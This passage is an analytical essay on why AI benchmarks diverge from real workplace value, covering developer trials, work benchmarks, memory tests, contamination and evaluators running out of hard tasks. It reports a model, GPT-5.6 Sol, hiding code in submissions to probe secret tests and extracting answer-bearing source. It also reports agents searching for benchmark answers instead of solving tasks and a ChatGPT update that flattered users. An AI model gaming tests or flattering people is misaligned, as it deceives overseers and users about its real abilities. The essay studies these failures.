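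Electric power is their main precedent. Factory owners who replaced a steam engine with an electric motor gained little at first, because they kept the shafts and belts that carried power from one big engine to every machine. The large gains came after they gave each machine its own motor, rearranged the building to suit the flow of work, and changed how they organised and trained their workers. This took about 40 years.

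Developing products can be slow too, especially where mistakes are dangerous. The health-software company Epic sold hospitals a tool for predicting sepsis. Researchers who checked it in use found that it missed two-thirds of the cases and burdened doctors with false alarms. People also leave good products unused. Narayanan and Kapoor point out in *A guide to understanding AI as normal technology* (2025) that almost a year after ChatGPT first offered reasoning models, fewer than 1% of its users were using them on any given day. Most people never opened the menu for choosing a model, and this limited use more than the models' abilities did. When OpenAI released GPT-5, which could decide for itself when to reason, the share among free users rose to 7% within days.

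Narayanan and Kapoor agree with Yao that exam scores are a poor guide to usefulness, since lawyers don't spend their days answering bar-exam questions. But they disagree with him about the remedy. A better test would help a hospital choose a product, but the hospital would still have to retrain its staff and decide who is responsible for an error.

Kapoor and Narayanan also put more weight on reliability. *Towards a Science of AI Agent Reliability* (Rabanser, Kapoor and colleagues, 2026), which both co-authored, examined 14 models for consistency, robustness, safety and predictability (whether one can tell in advance when a model will fail). It found that large gains in ability had brought only small gains in reliability. The models predate the big advances of 2026, so the finding may no longer hold as strongly.

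The comparison with electricity probably overstates the delay for office work. Companies can install a coding agent without rebuilding a factory, and the revenue figures show that many customers have already done so. But Narayanan and Kapoor would predict the queue at code review, because companies sped up one step of the work without changing the steps around it.

### Trials with software developers

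METR ran the best-known experiment on AI and real work between February and June 2025. It studied 16 experienced engineers working on open-source projects and randomly decided, for each task, whether they could use AI. According to Fortune, the engineers expected AI to speed them up. Tasks took 19% longer with AI (95% confidence interval 2% to 39%), and the engineers overestimated its benefit by about 40 percentage points on average. At the time, the best models could already solve 40% to 52% of the bug reports in SWE-bench Verified by themselves.

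METR (2026) began a follow-up in August 2025 with 57 developers, ten of them from the first trial, and more than 800 tasks. With AI, the returning developers took 18% less time (confidence interval 38% less to 9% more) and the new ones took 4% less (15% less to 9% more), so neither result rules out zero effect. METR still thinks that AI was probably speeding developers up by early 2026, and that the trial missed much of the benefit. More developers than before refused to do half their work without AI, even for $50 an hour, and 30% to 50% of those who took part held back some tasks to avoid having to do them without AI.

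One participant avoided submitting tasks that AI could finish in two hours but that would take 20 hours by hand. Suppose a developer has two such tasks and eight others that take five hours with or without AI. AI cuts the total from 80 hours to 44, but if the developer submits only the eight ordinary tasks, the trial will show no effect. An outside reanalysis supports the concern that leaving out such tasks hides some of AI's benefit. TFD (2026), in *Assessing heterogeneity in METR's late 2025 developer productivity experiment*, found a 6% speed-up overall but 12% on tasks that developers had expected AI to shorten a lot.

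People's own estimates are far higher. METR (2026) surveyed 349 technical workers early that year, and their median estimate was that AI made them three times as fast but made their work only 1.4 to 2 times as valuable. Speed and value can differ because someone may use AI to build a polished dashboard that the project barely needed. Even the lower figures may be too high. Only about 2% of the people METR emailed replied, and METR's own staff, who knew about the earlier trial, reported the smallest gains. METR could inspect the public work of two respondents who claimed at least a tenfold gain, and was confident that both had exaggerated.

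METR has since tried giving everyone the same task, so that participants can't hold back the best tasks. Its *Measuring AI Uplift on a Fixed Research Task* (2026) describes a pilot in which people had eight hours of active work to make a model-training script run faster, using either Claude Opus 4.6 or the newer Fable 5. The Fable 5 group needed about 4.4 hours to match what the other group achieved in eight, a 1.8-fold speed-up. Everyone used AI, so the pilot doesn't measure how much AI helps in total. A script's running time is also much easier to measure than most of what a company wants.

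Records of finished work provide another check. Epoch AI examined changes to Codex, OpenAI's coding tool, and found that on a small but growing share of days, a single contributor's accepted work would have taken an experienced developer more than 24 hours without AI. However, three AI models made the time estimates, and people who build a coding agent are probably unusually good at using one.

### Code that passes the tests

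Models could solve half of a benchmark while slowing programmers down. One possible reason, which METR (2026) investigated, is that the benchmark and the job differ in who judges the work. Four maintainers, the people who decide what goes into a project, reviewed 296 patches that five models had written for SWE-bench Verified. The maintainers didn't know whether a patch came from a person or a model.

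Maintainers can be inconsistent, so METR also showed them 47 human patches that the projects had accepted. The maintainers approved only 68% of these. METR therefore divided each model's approval rate by 68%, so that a model with a rate of 34% would score 50%. After this adjustment, the models still scored about 24 percentage points lower with the maintainers than with the automatic tests. About half of the patches that passed the tests would have failed review. Some were untidy or ignored the project's conventions, and others didn't fix the bug or broke something else.

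This result supports Yao's claim that a benchmark can reward something different from useful work. It is weaker evidence that the models lacked the ability to do such work, because each had one attempt and no chance to answer the reviewers. METR thinks better instructions might fix many of the faults. The newest model in the study was Claude Sonnet 4.5, from September 2025. METR found only weak evidence that maintainers' approval was rising more slowly than the test scores.

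Discussion with reviewers can turn an imperfect patch into an acceptable one. *When AI Teammates Meet Code Review* (Nachuma and Zibran, 2026) found that agents' changes succeeded when the agents responded to comments and moved closer to what the reviewers expected. OpenAI notes that open-source bug reports also often follow a long exchange between maintainers and contributors, so the description, final code and tests don't always fit together as a self-contained task. A test may even reject a good solution because it checks for the particular change that the humans made.

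### Two different pictures of paid work

Outside programming, the results of two benchmarks from 2025 seem to conflict. OpenAI's GDPval contains 1,320 tasks from 44 occupations in the nine sectors that contribute most to US GDP. Professionals with an average of 14 years' experience based the tasks on their own work, such as a legal brief or a nursing care plan. Other professionals compared a model's result with a human expert's without knowing which was which. Claude Opus 4.1 won or tied 47.6% of these comparisons in the original study. OpenAI reported 70.9% for GPT-5.2 in December 2025 and 83.0% for GPT-5.4 in March 2026.

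The Remote Labor Index, by the Center for AI Safety and the data company Scale AI (Mazeika, Gatti and colleagues, 2025), tests AI agents on 240 freelance projects. Evaluators decide whether a reasonable client would accept the AI's work as at least equal to the freelancer's. When the index launched, the best agent, Manus, succeeded on 2.5% of the projects. Claude Opus 4.5 later reached 3.75%.

The benchmarks differ in ways that explain most of this gap:

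| | GDPval | Remote Labor Index |
|---|---|---|
| Average human time | about 7 hours | about 29 hours |
| Typical result | document, slides or spreadsheet | video, 3D model, game, design or data analysis |
| Basis of the score | preferred to, or tied with, an expert's work | acceptable to a paying client |

Language models work well with text and spreadsheets, but editing an animation requires watching and listening to it. Large projects also give a model more chances to fail. If a project has five parts and the agent gets each one right 48% of the time, it completes 0.48⁵, or about 2.5%, of projects. The close match with the two launch scores is a coincidence, but the example shows that both could be accurate. Scoring methods also differ. A grader can prefer one of two reports even when neither is ready to send, while a client will reject a design that looks finished if one file is missing.

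GDPval is also easier for models than office work, because its instructions are complete. GPT-5 did worse when OpenAI shortened them so that it had to work out more of the context itself. *Evaluating Recent Model Releases on GDPx* (Kan, Megalaa and colleagues, 2026) argues that GDPval is wrong to choose fields by their share of GDP, because AI's effects are very uneven and many tasks aren't worth the price of a leading model. The paper promotes a rival benchmark, but its point about price is sound, because a model can match an expert on a task and still not be worth buying for it.

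A newer test holds models to an employer's standard. Epoch AI gave six models 11 tasks from its own work, including designing graphics and drafting short research articles (Mantell and Stewart, 2026, *The Epoch Brief*). Models had to find context and use tools as an employee would. *We tried to automate Epoch* (Hong, Burnham and Bye, 2026) reports that the best two, Claude Fable 5.1 and GPT-6 Astra, met 65% of the requirements on average. An update, *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?* (Hong, 2026), found that those newer models and four others still fell short of Epoch's standard for its employees.

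Eleven tasks at one research institute are a small sample, and meeting 65% of the requirements doesn't mean providing 65% of the value. An article that meets two-thirds of them may save its editor a day, or it may take longer to repair than to write afresh. Still, these are among the strongest public models of late 2026, and their success in mathematics hasn't yet extended to doing all of a fairly ordinary research job. Hong and colleagues partly agree with Yao about why benchmarks give a different impression. Benchmark designers choose tasks that are easy to grade and hard for the last generation of models, and developers sometimes train for the test.

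### Putting a customer into the test

Yao's first complaint about evaluation setups was that they assume a model works alone. He had already helped write a benchmark without that assumption, tau-bench (2024), in which the model acts as a customer-service agent for a shop or an airline. The model has a policy to follow and tools for reading and changing a database. A second language model plays the customer, using private instructions about what the customer wants, which it reveals gradually. A program then compares the final database with the correct one, so a model that sends a refund to the wrong card fails even if its replies are polite.

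Customers need the agent to work every time, so tau-bench also reports pass^k, the chance that all k attempts at the same task succeed. This is the opposite of pass@k, which needs only one success. If a model succeeds in c of n attempts, the estimate for that task is

C(c, k) / C(n, k),

where C(n, k) is the number of ways to choose k attempts from n. With six successes in eight attempts, the estimate for two in a row is 15/28, or 54%. If every attempt has the same independent chance p of success, pass^k is simply pᵏ.

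| Success rate per attempt | At least one of 8 succeeds | All 8 succeed |
|---|---|---|
| 60% | 99.9% | 1.7% |
| 80% | over 99.9% | 17% |
| 95% | over 99.9% | 66% |
| 99% | over 99.9% | 92% |

TinyFish gives the original results for GPT-4o, now a very old model. It succeeded on about 61% of single attempts at shop tasks, but it succeeded eight times out of eight (pass^8) on fewer than 25% of the tasks. If every task had the same 61% chance of success, pass^8 would be only 1.9%, so GPT-4o must have been dependable on some tasks and poor on others. For example, if it always solved a quarter of them and solved the rest 48% of the time, its average would be 61% and its pass^8 about 25%.

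A company that can tell which quarter of the tasks is safe to give a model can hand those over and keep people on the rest. Otherwise, someone has to check everything, and much of the saving disappears. A model that can flag when it is likely to fail may therefore be more useful than one with a slightly higher average score.

A successor, tau²-bench (Barres, Dong and colleagues, 2025), tested the autonomy assumption. It added a telephone company whose customers must do some of the work themselves, such as changing a setting on their phone. On the same problems, the models' success rate was roughly 20 percentage points lower when they had to guide a customer than when they did everything themselves. As Yao argued, a test without people can overstate a model's ability.

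The weakness didn't last long in the benchmark. By December 2025, OpenAI was reporting 98.7% for GPT-5.2 on the telephone tasks. As Yao's loop predicts, developers improved quickly once a test rewarded the skill. But the simulated customers have clear goals and never lose patience, so a near-perfect score doesn't show how the model would handle a caller who misreads the screen, gets angry and hangs up.

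### Letting the model remember

Yao's second complaint, about tasks that start with an empty memory, can also be tested. *ReasoningBank* (Ouyang, Yan and colleagues, 2025) gave agents tasks one after another and let them save short lessons from their successes and failures. In one test, the agents worked on SWE-bench Verified, where many of the bug reports come from the same project. With the lessons, Gemini 2.5 Pro's success rate rose from 54.0% to 57.4%, and it needed slightly fewer steps.

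Memory helped, but far less than it helped the hypothetical agent B, which improved from 40% to 90%. Two bugs in one project may have less in common than Yao supposed. Or Patel may be right that written notes are a poor substitute for the familiarity an engineer gains with the code.

A model can improve greatly on the right kind of task. In *Dynamic Cheatsheet* (Suzgun, Yuksekgonul and colleagues, 2025), GPT-4o kept notes while solving a series of puzzles that involve combining four numbers to make 24. It came up with a short program to search the combinations, then saved and reused it. Its success rate rose from about 10% to 99%. However, the same method solved every puzzle, which is rarely true of the tasks in a week's work.

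More memory can also hinder an agent. *LifelongAgentBench* (Zheng, Cai and colleagues, 2025) gave agents related tasks involving databases, operating systems and stores of linked facts. Simply showing a model its earlier attempts had limited value, because much of the material was irrelevant and used up the limited amount of text the model could read. An agent has to choose what to keep, and these experiments suggest that models in 2025 weren't very good at this. OpenAI's memory features made a far larger difference to GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3, but they preserved its reasoning within a single game instead of carrying lessons from one task to another.

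EconoTimes' *ORGWorld Benchmark Finds AI Agents Struggle in Simulated Workdays* (2026) describes a December 2026 test in which 18 models worked through simulated nine-hour days, following an organisation's rules as their responsibilities changed. The best model, Claude Fable 5.2, completed 69.6% of the days, while 13 of the models completed fewer than 20%. Given the top score, this benchmark may soon become too easy too. It still covers only one day at a time, whereas employees build up knowledge of a workplace over months.

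These results partly support Yao's criticism, but they also help his critics. Once researchers removed the independence assumption, the more realistic test worked and revealed an ability that ordinary models lacked, since they gained only modestly from remembering.

### Evaluating AI in a workplace

Some researchers want to evaluate AI in use, because no simulation can settle whether it helps a particular organisation. *Reality Check* (Schwartz, Chowdhury and colleagues, 2025) distinguishes a system's immediate output from what happens after people act on it. Benchmarks measure the output, so an evaluator has to watch people work with an assistant to learn whether it improves the quality of their work.

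*Making AI Evaluation Deployment-Relevant Through Context Specification* (Holmes, Lacerda and Schwartz, 2026) uses the example of a publicly owned railway that wants AI to rank applicants for safety-critical jobs. A benchmark could measure how accurately the system ranks them. But busy recruiters might look only at the names near the top, so the order could affect who gets hired even when the scores are nearly equal. The railway's managers also want to know whether the tool saves time or creates rework, and whether their staff will lose skills. Holmes and colleagues propose that evaluators first write down these concerns, then decide what they could observe to address each one.

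*CIRCLE* (Schwartz, Westling and colleagues, 2027) extends this into a six-stage process that ends with continued monitoring, because people may use a tool differently after the first few weeks. Schwartz and colleagues point out that current estimates of AI's return on investment come from surveys of executives, who may report what they hope for or what they want investors to hear. They also admit that the process may be too demanding for many teams to carry out alone. Both papers illustrate their methods with invented cases, so it is not yet known whether such evaluations lead companies to better decisions.

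### How to tell the explanations apart

The three explanations lead to different predictions about what would raise a company's output:

| Change | If tests are the problem | If abilities are missing | If adoption is slow |
|---|---|---|---|
| The company gets a model that does better on realistic tests | output rises soon | output rises only if the model gained the missing ability | output rises little at first |
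| The company keeps the same model for three years | little further gain | little further gain | output keeps rising as work changes |
| A new company plans its work around the same model | little advantage over an old company | little advantage over an old company | large advantage over an old company |

Researchers could test the second prediction with data like Chen and Stratton's by following companies that stayed with one model, but this would be difficult because suppliers replace their models every few months. They could separate the causes better with an experiment that gave one group of teams a stronger model, a second group help reorganising code review, a third both, and a fourth neither. If the stronger model increased finished work only in teams with faster review, that would strongly support Narayanan and Kapoor's explanation.

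The causes can still be hard to separate. A long review queue may mean that the company has been slow to change its procedures, or that the agent's code is too unreliable to accept without a careful look. Both are probably true. Chen and Stratton found more comments and revisions as well as longer waits, which suggests that quality was part of the problem. A model that reviewers could trust would shorten the queue without anyone reorganising the team.

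Customer service is the clearest place to check Yao's explanation that unrealistic tests are the main obstacle. Realistic benchmarks appeared early there, and by the end of 2025 models had nearly reached the top score on one of them. If Yao is right, companies should since have let AI handle many more conversations from start to finish, with fewer complaints and fewer transfers to a person. If they have hardly done so, the simulated customers may still be too easy, or unrealistic tests may not have been the main obstacle.

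## Whether designing evaluations has become the scarce work

Yao ended his argument by advising researchers to build new evaluation setups. Many had already started working on evaluation. NeurIPS, one of the largest machine-learning conferences, opened a separate track for datasets and benchmarks in 2021, and submissions to it more than quadrupled between 2022 and 2025.

| Year | Datasets and benchmarks submissions | Main track submissions | Ratio |
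|---|---|---|---|
| 2022 | 447 | 10,411 | 4.3% |
| 2023 | 985 | 12,343 | 8.0% |
| 2024 | 1,820 | 15,671 | 11.6% |
| 2025 | 1,995 | 21,575 | 9.2% |

The track grew much faster than the rest of the conference until 2024 and more slowly after that. Authors submitted their 2025 papers in May, a month after Yao's essay appeared, so the table can't show whether anybody took his advice. For 2026 the organisers renamed it the Evaluations and Datasets track. The counts are at best a rough guide to attention to evaluation, since the track also accepts training data and many papers that introduce a benchmark go to the main track.

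Citations have become harder to interpret since Yao compared ImageNet with AlexNet. *Judging LLM-as-a-Judge with MT-Bench and Chatbot Arena*, a well-known 2023 paper, introduced two ways of testing chatbots and studied using one language model to grade another. Someone who cites it may be reporting a test score or explaining how they graded a model's attempts during training.

Investors valued LMArena, the company behind the Chatbot Arena leaderboard, at $1.7 billion in January 2026. But six months later Mercor, whose experts mainly produce training material, was seeking a valuation of $20 billion, and one environment builder received far more requests for training tasks than for benchmarks. Buyers therefore seem to value skill in writing and grading tasks mostly because models can train on the results.

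Computing power is a poor indicator of the effort that goes into evaluation. Anthropic's *Measurements for understanding the pace of AI development inside frontier labs* proposes that developers publish how they allocate their computing power, and includes a snapshot of the company's own allocation. But a reinforcement learning run grades every attempt a model makes, so much of the computing power used for evaluation is counted as training. And the months an expert spends deciding what to test use hardly any computing power.

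### Running out of hard tasks

The best evidence that evaluation design has become the scarce work is that even skilled evaluators now have trouble measuring leading models. METR's *February 2026 progress report* (2026) says that most of the tasks behind its original time-horizon measurements took people eight hours or less. METR had just added longer tasks, but leading models were already close to solving the whole set. In April, Lee's *Why it's getting harder to measure AI performance* (2026) warned that METR's time-horizon chart might soon be obsolete.

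Tasks that a model nearly always solves reveal little about its limit. In the curve that METR fits, a task that the model solves with probability p provides information in proportion to p(1 − p), which is 0.25 for a task with even odds and about 0.02 for one the model solves 98% of the time. According to *You're gonna need a bigger boat*, Claude Opus 4.6 solved 98% of the 82 tasks that take people less than four minutes. Together, those tasks provide about as much information as six tasks with even odds, and most of it is about the short-task end of the curve, far from the model's limit.

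The obvious remedy is to write more long tasks. According to the same article, METR has the money to do this but has added few. Part of the reason is that each task takes so much time, even with enough funding. Somebody has to invent a 32-hour task, check that it is possible, and find specialists who will each spend most of a working week attempting it. Costs have also grown. In *We're actually running out of benchmarks to upper bound AI*, a METR researcher writing in a personal capacity recalls that academics were shocked in 2024 when GPQA, a set of graduate-level science questions, cost about $100,000. The estimated cost of timing people on 50 long tasks is at least ten times that.

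By June, METR (2026) had concluded that it needed more hard tasks to set an upper bound on the abilities of Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5 by testing alone. It had tried to get a quick bound with 38 of its hardest software tasks but couldn't. The model solved some tasks that no public model had solved before. METR still thought Mythos 5 probably couldn't fully automate research projects that last several weeks, but it based this partly on the general trend and on information from Anthropic.

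The shortage eased later in the year. METR designed harder tasks, and in November it could again report time horizons for the best public models. Good evaluators can evidently catch up, but they may have to do so repeatedly because horizons are growing about tenfold a year.

### Noisy results and rising bills

Even when a model fails often enough for evaluators to estimate its horizon, the estimate can depend on a few tasks. About 15% of the tasks in METR's older set are public. METR's *Impact of modelling assumptions on time horizon results* (2026) found that leaving these out made little difference for most models but cut the horizon of Claude Opus 4.6 by 40%. The drop came from excluding the model's high scores on RE-Bench, a group of research-engineering tasks, though those scores seemed legitimate.

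METR is also unsure how long the tasks take people. One correction for this would lower the horizons of leading models by about 30%, but the right correction could be anything from 0% to 60%. ErnestScribbler calculated that a systematic error as large as the typical difference between two people would shift the horizons by a factor of 2.3 in either direction, so a reported horizon of 12 hours could really be about 5 hours or 28.

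Running a benchmark is cheaper than creating one, but the cost varies a lot. For the *Holistic Agent Leaderboard*, Kapoor, Stroebl and colleagues (2025) ran nine models on nine benchmarks. The 21,730 attempts cost about $40,000, or $1.84 each. A single evaluation of GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3 cost between $17,000 and $26,000. Repeating a test to get a steadier average gets expensive quickly, because halving the random error takes four times as many runs. More runs also don't correct the error caused by an unrepresentative choice of tasks.

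Kapoor and colleagues also used AI to read the records of the attempts, and found behaviour that the scores didn't show, including agents that searched the web for the benchmark instead of solving the task. A university group can afford $1.84 per attempt, but it also needs someone to decide which shortcuts count as cheating.

### Three time horizons for one model

That decision can matter more than anything else in an evaluation. In June, METR (2026) tested OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol and detected more cheating than in any public model it had tested with the same harness. In one task the model hid code in its intermediate submissions to reveal information about the secret tests, and in another it extracted source code that contained the expected answer.

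| Treatment of cheating | Time horizon | 95% confidence interval |
|---|---|---|
| Count it as failure | 11.3 hours | 5 to 40 hours |
| Leave those attempts out | 71 hours | 13 to 11,400 hours |
| Count it as success | over 270 hours | none given |

METR normally counts cheating as failure. This is a sensible rule for judging whether a model followed instructions, but it may underestimate ability, because a model that cheated might have been able to find the answer honestly. Counting cheating as success may overestimate ability. Excluding these attempts left METR with no data on several of the long tasks that matter most. The upper end of that interval, 11,400 hours, is more than five years of full-time work.

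METR considered none of the three numbers robust. It used benchmark scores that OpenAI shared and the long-term trend to conclude that GPT-5.6 Sol was not far ahead of other models. That was reasonable, but an evaluator who uses the trend to interpret a doubtful result may miss the first model that departs from it.

### When tests are not enough

Evaluators have responded by relying on other kinds of evidence. When Anthropic released Claude Opus 4.6, the model had reached the top of the company's tests for a dangerous level of research ability, so Anthropic asked 16 of its researchers whether the model could fully replace an entry-level remote colleague. They said no. The METR researcher who describes this episode notes that outsiders may distrust a company's survey of its own staff.

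METR's own evaluations changed too. For Claude Mythos 5.1, METR (2026) relied mainly on what Anthropic told it, including scores on 212 benchmarks, answers to a questionnaire and an interview with an employee. METR added a few tests during ten business days of access. METR (2026) tested Claude Opus 5.5 on five of its own tasks over a similar period. METR (2026) then judged Claude Mythos 5.2 a substantial step above Fable 5.1 on tasks with checkable results, based mainly on what Anthropic shared and the model's performance on a single task, a restricted version of a public contest to train a small language model as fast as possible.

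Anthropic didn't pay for these evaluations, but it could review and edit the published summaries, and METR approved the final text. Better tests would remove only part of evaluators' dependence on the company. They also need time with an unreleased model and access to people who know how the company uses it, which only the company can grant.

Other methods have drawbacks too. Trials that measure how much AI speeds people up take a long time to organise, and METR's pilot with Fable 5 studied only one task. The answers to unsolved mathematics problems are hard to leak in advance, but each problem works for only one round of testing because its solution may end up in the next model's training data. The METR researcher expects that by mid-2027, at the current pace, no benchmark made before 2027 will be able to rule out dangerous abilities in a leading model.

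### What a score measures

A test can be hard, expensive and free of cheating and still measure the wrong thing. Psychologists use the term "construct validity" for whether a test measures what its name suggests. In *Measuring what Matters*, Bean, Kearns and colleagues (2025) had 29 experts review 445 language-model benchmarks from leading conferences. Only 16% of them came with a statistical test or an estimate of uncertainty for comparing models, so readers of the rest had to guess whether a small lead meant anything.

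Mathematics contests that forbid calculators are one example. Their problems use numbers that are easy to work with, so a model that does well may still fail at the same kind of problem with awkward numbers. Calling the result "mathematical reasoning" claims more than the test supports. A second set of contest problems wouldn't reveal the mistake, because it would have easy numbers too.

METR's time horizon has a similar difficulty, which METR explains. *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* says the tasks come mainly from software engineering, machine learning and cybersecurity, and are self-contained so that people and models have a fair chance. A two-hour task is therefore one that would take a new employee or freelancer two hours, while someone who knew the project well might need only 20 minutes. The article in Transformer objects that people use the chart to argue that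 AI may soon replace a large share of office workers. METR's measure may be valid for comparing models on neat technical tasks but not for making that prediction.

Lewis (2026), in *General capability*, adds that scores rank models but don't measure how much better one is than another. Points on a benchmark, unlike degrees on a thermometer, aren't guaranteed to be equal steps. Suppose one model raises the score on one test from 50% to 60%, and its successor raises the score on another from 90% to 95%. The first gain is larger in percentage points, but the second removes half of the remaining errors while the first removes only a fifth. A claim that progress has sped up or slowed down may depend on which calculation someone prefers.

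Everyone in the debate over the second half needs to compare the size of improvements, but this is hard to do. METR measures progress in human working time, which gives the numbers a clearer meaning, but Nguyen and Fithian's reanalysis suggests that equal-looking increases in time horizon can differ in difficulty.

### Leaked questions and flattering scores

Contamination, in which test material gets into the training data, makes a score hard to trust even when the test is valid. To measure its effect, Zhang, Da and colleagues (2024) wrote 1,205 new problems to match GSM8K, a popular set of primary-school mathematics questions. *A Careful Examination of Large Language Model Performance on Grade School Arithmetic* reports that accuracy fell by up to 8% on the new problems. Models that were more likely to generate the original questions word for word tended to lose more. The leading models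 lost very little, so contamination had inflated some scores but did not account for the field's progress.

Developers can also mislead people by choosing which results to show. *The Leaderboard Illusion*, by Singh, Nan and colleagues (2025), examined Chatbot Arena, where users vote for the better of two anonymous answers. Meta had privately tested 27 versions of its models there before releasing Llama 4. An experimental version tuned for conversation reached second place on the public leaderboard, while the downloadable version later ranked around 32nd.

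Private testing can raise a score even if all the versions tested are equally good. Suppose 27 such versions each get a score with a random error of about 10 points. The luckiest will score about 20 points too high on average, and the developer can publish that one and withhold the rest. Further votes will correct the error as long as the same version stays on the leaderboard. LMArena replied that any developer could submit models for testing, but a large company can afford to submit far more.

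The leaderboard's data were also unevenly distributed. Singh and colleagues estimated that OpenAI and Google each received about a fifth of the voting data, while 83 open models together received about 30%. They then trained a model on different mixtures of data. When the share of Arena data rose from 0% to 70%, the model's win rate on a related test rose from 23.5% to 49.9%, but its MMLU score did not improve.

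This experiment shows a tension in Yao's advice. He wants evaluations to guide training, but training a model on feedback from a test makes its score on that test weaker evidence that it has improved at anything else. Using a test only to choose between finished models weakens the evidence less, and the rankings of ImageNet models held up after years of such use. Training on tasks that closely resemble the test has a much stronger effect.

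*Over eight months of progress in two* raises the possibility that Anthropic tunes its models more heavily to its internal benchmarks, which would make its own capability index rise faster than Epoch AI's independent one. A developer can guard against this by keeping a second test that nobody uses during training. But the second test also costs money, and it gradually loses its independence if disappointing results lead the team to change the next model. A company that takes Yao's advice therefore keeps needing new tests, which is a better reason to call evaluation scarce than the number of benchmark papers.

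### Products built with few formal tests

Some successful products seem to have needed very little evaluation design. Boris Cherny, who created Anthropic's coding agent Claude Code, explained on the *Latent Space* podcast in 2025 why his team let the agent search a project's files instead of building an index for it. The team had some internal benchmarks but relied mostly on the impressions of users. Those users were programmers at Anthropic, who could try a change and report problems within hours.

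OpenAI's release of a version of ChatGPT that flattered users, in April 2025, shows the value of judgement even better. The company's usual tests and a trial with a small group of users both looked good, but some expert testers said the model's behaviour felt slightly off. OpenAI released the update anyway and began to withdraw it within days. It admitted that it had no launch test for flattery and promised to add one.

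The usual reply is that teams are evaluating their product systematically when they use it all day, notice failures and fix them, even if nobody writes down a score. Shreya Shankar made this argument in *In Defense of AI Evals, for Everyone* (2025), during a public dispute over whether start-ups need formal tests. Teams building coding agents also benefit from the extensive coding tests that model developers have already run.

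Shankar is right about what these teams do, but if evaluation includes every opinion anyone has about a product, Yao's claim is less interesting, because people have always had to decide whether their software was any good. The claim is new only if deliberate work on measurement now improves products more than the same effort spent elsewhere. That may not be true of a coding tool that programmers build for themselves. The case is stronger where the builders can't judge the result. A programmer can't tell from using a medical assistant whether its advice about a drug is safe, and a patient may not be able to either.

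The ChatGPT episode also shows how informal judgement and formal tests can work together. The expert testers noticed a problem that nobody had thought to measure, and a test can check every later version for it with little extra work. Cursor's benchmark and Tencent's use of feedback on Hunyuan 3 also began with real use and led to repeatable tests, and the difficult part in each case was noticing what mattered.

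### Whether AI can design the tests

AI already does much of the work of building and improving models. Anthropic estimated that Claude led 26% of the company's AI research and development in August 2026, up from under 1% in February (Campbell, 2026, *Anthropic says Claude 'leads' 26 percent of its AI R&D work*). Claude worked under human supervision in both months, and Anthropic used its own models to rate who had led each piece of work.

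A model's ratings might overstate its own share of the work, but a constant bias can't explain the increase. If the raters had wrongly credited Claude with 10% of the work that people led, the February figure would have been at least 10%. Either Claude took over a good deal of work in six months, or the work changed in a way that made the ratings less accurate. The figure also doesn't show which work Claude led, so a person may still have chosen the goal and decided whether the result was worth keeping.

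Choosing what to do next is closer to the skill evaluation requires. The Next Web's *Anthropic says Claude writes 80% of its own code* describes an internal experiment in which Claude suggested the next step at difficult points in real research sessions. Its success rate rose from 51% in November 2025 to 64% in April 2026. BeInCrypto's *Anthropic Admits AI Is Learning to Build Better AI Faster Than Expected* adds that these points came just before a researcher took a wrong turn.

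People are easier to beat when they are about to make a mistake. Suppose researchers take a wrong turn at 10 of every 100 decisions, and Claude would do better at 64% of those, or about six. If it would do worse at 30% of the other 90, it would make 27 decisions worse. Its advice could still help a researcher who already suspects something is wrong. According to BeInCrypto, Anthropic cautioned that Claude hadn't shown the taste to choose which problems matter most.

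METR found a similar weakness in its June test of Mythos 5. On an open-ended research task, the model made poor choices about which measures of success to focus on and which information to prioritise. An agent with this fault could run an experiment correctly but optimise the wrong measure.

In the November study by Kinniment and colleagues, METR asked models to propose new evaluations, which its researchers then scored. METR's staff found none of the designs useful, but Newsroom America also reports that newer models such as Claude Opus 5.5 reached "borderline above the bar", compared with "clearly below the bar" a year earlier. Both results can hold if a design can barely pass METR's bar and still not be worth using. On that reading, models went from clearly inadequate to nearly good enough in a year, but have not yet produced an evaluation that METR wanted.

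Other results from 2026 also suggest that the work isn't fully automated. METR was uncertain but thought it unlikely that Claude Mythos 5.2 could fully automate AI research. *Can AI automate AI R&D yet?* (Owen, 2026) answers "No", based on early results on Epoch AI's InnovationEval.

How long this scarcity will last depends on the part of evaluation. Models can already write many questions, build parts of an environment and check thousands of attempts for signs of cheating. If their designs improve as much in the next year as they did in the last, specialists may soon spend more time choosing between proposed tests than writing them. Matt Putz, who co-wrote the METR study, expects that trends on work without checkable results will remain hard to establish, so any precise date for when the scarcity will end would be unreliable.

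Deciding what counts as success will probably stay with people for longer. An AI could interview a hospital's nurses and draft an excellent test of a scheduling tool, but the nurses would still have to say whether they cared more about short shifts or predictable ones. They might change their minds after using the tool for six months, and designing the test faster wouldn't shorten that wait. Developers also have reason to keep people in charge of the final check. GPT-5.6 Sol exploited flaws in tests that METR had designed carefully, so a company that let such a model write the tests for its successor would need an independent way to check whether those tests worked.
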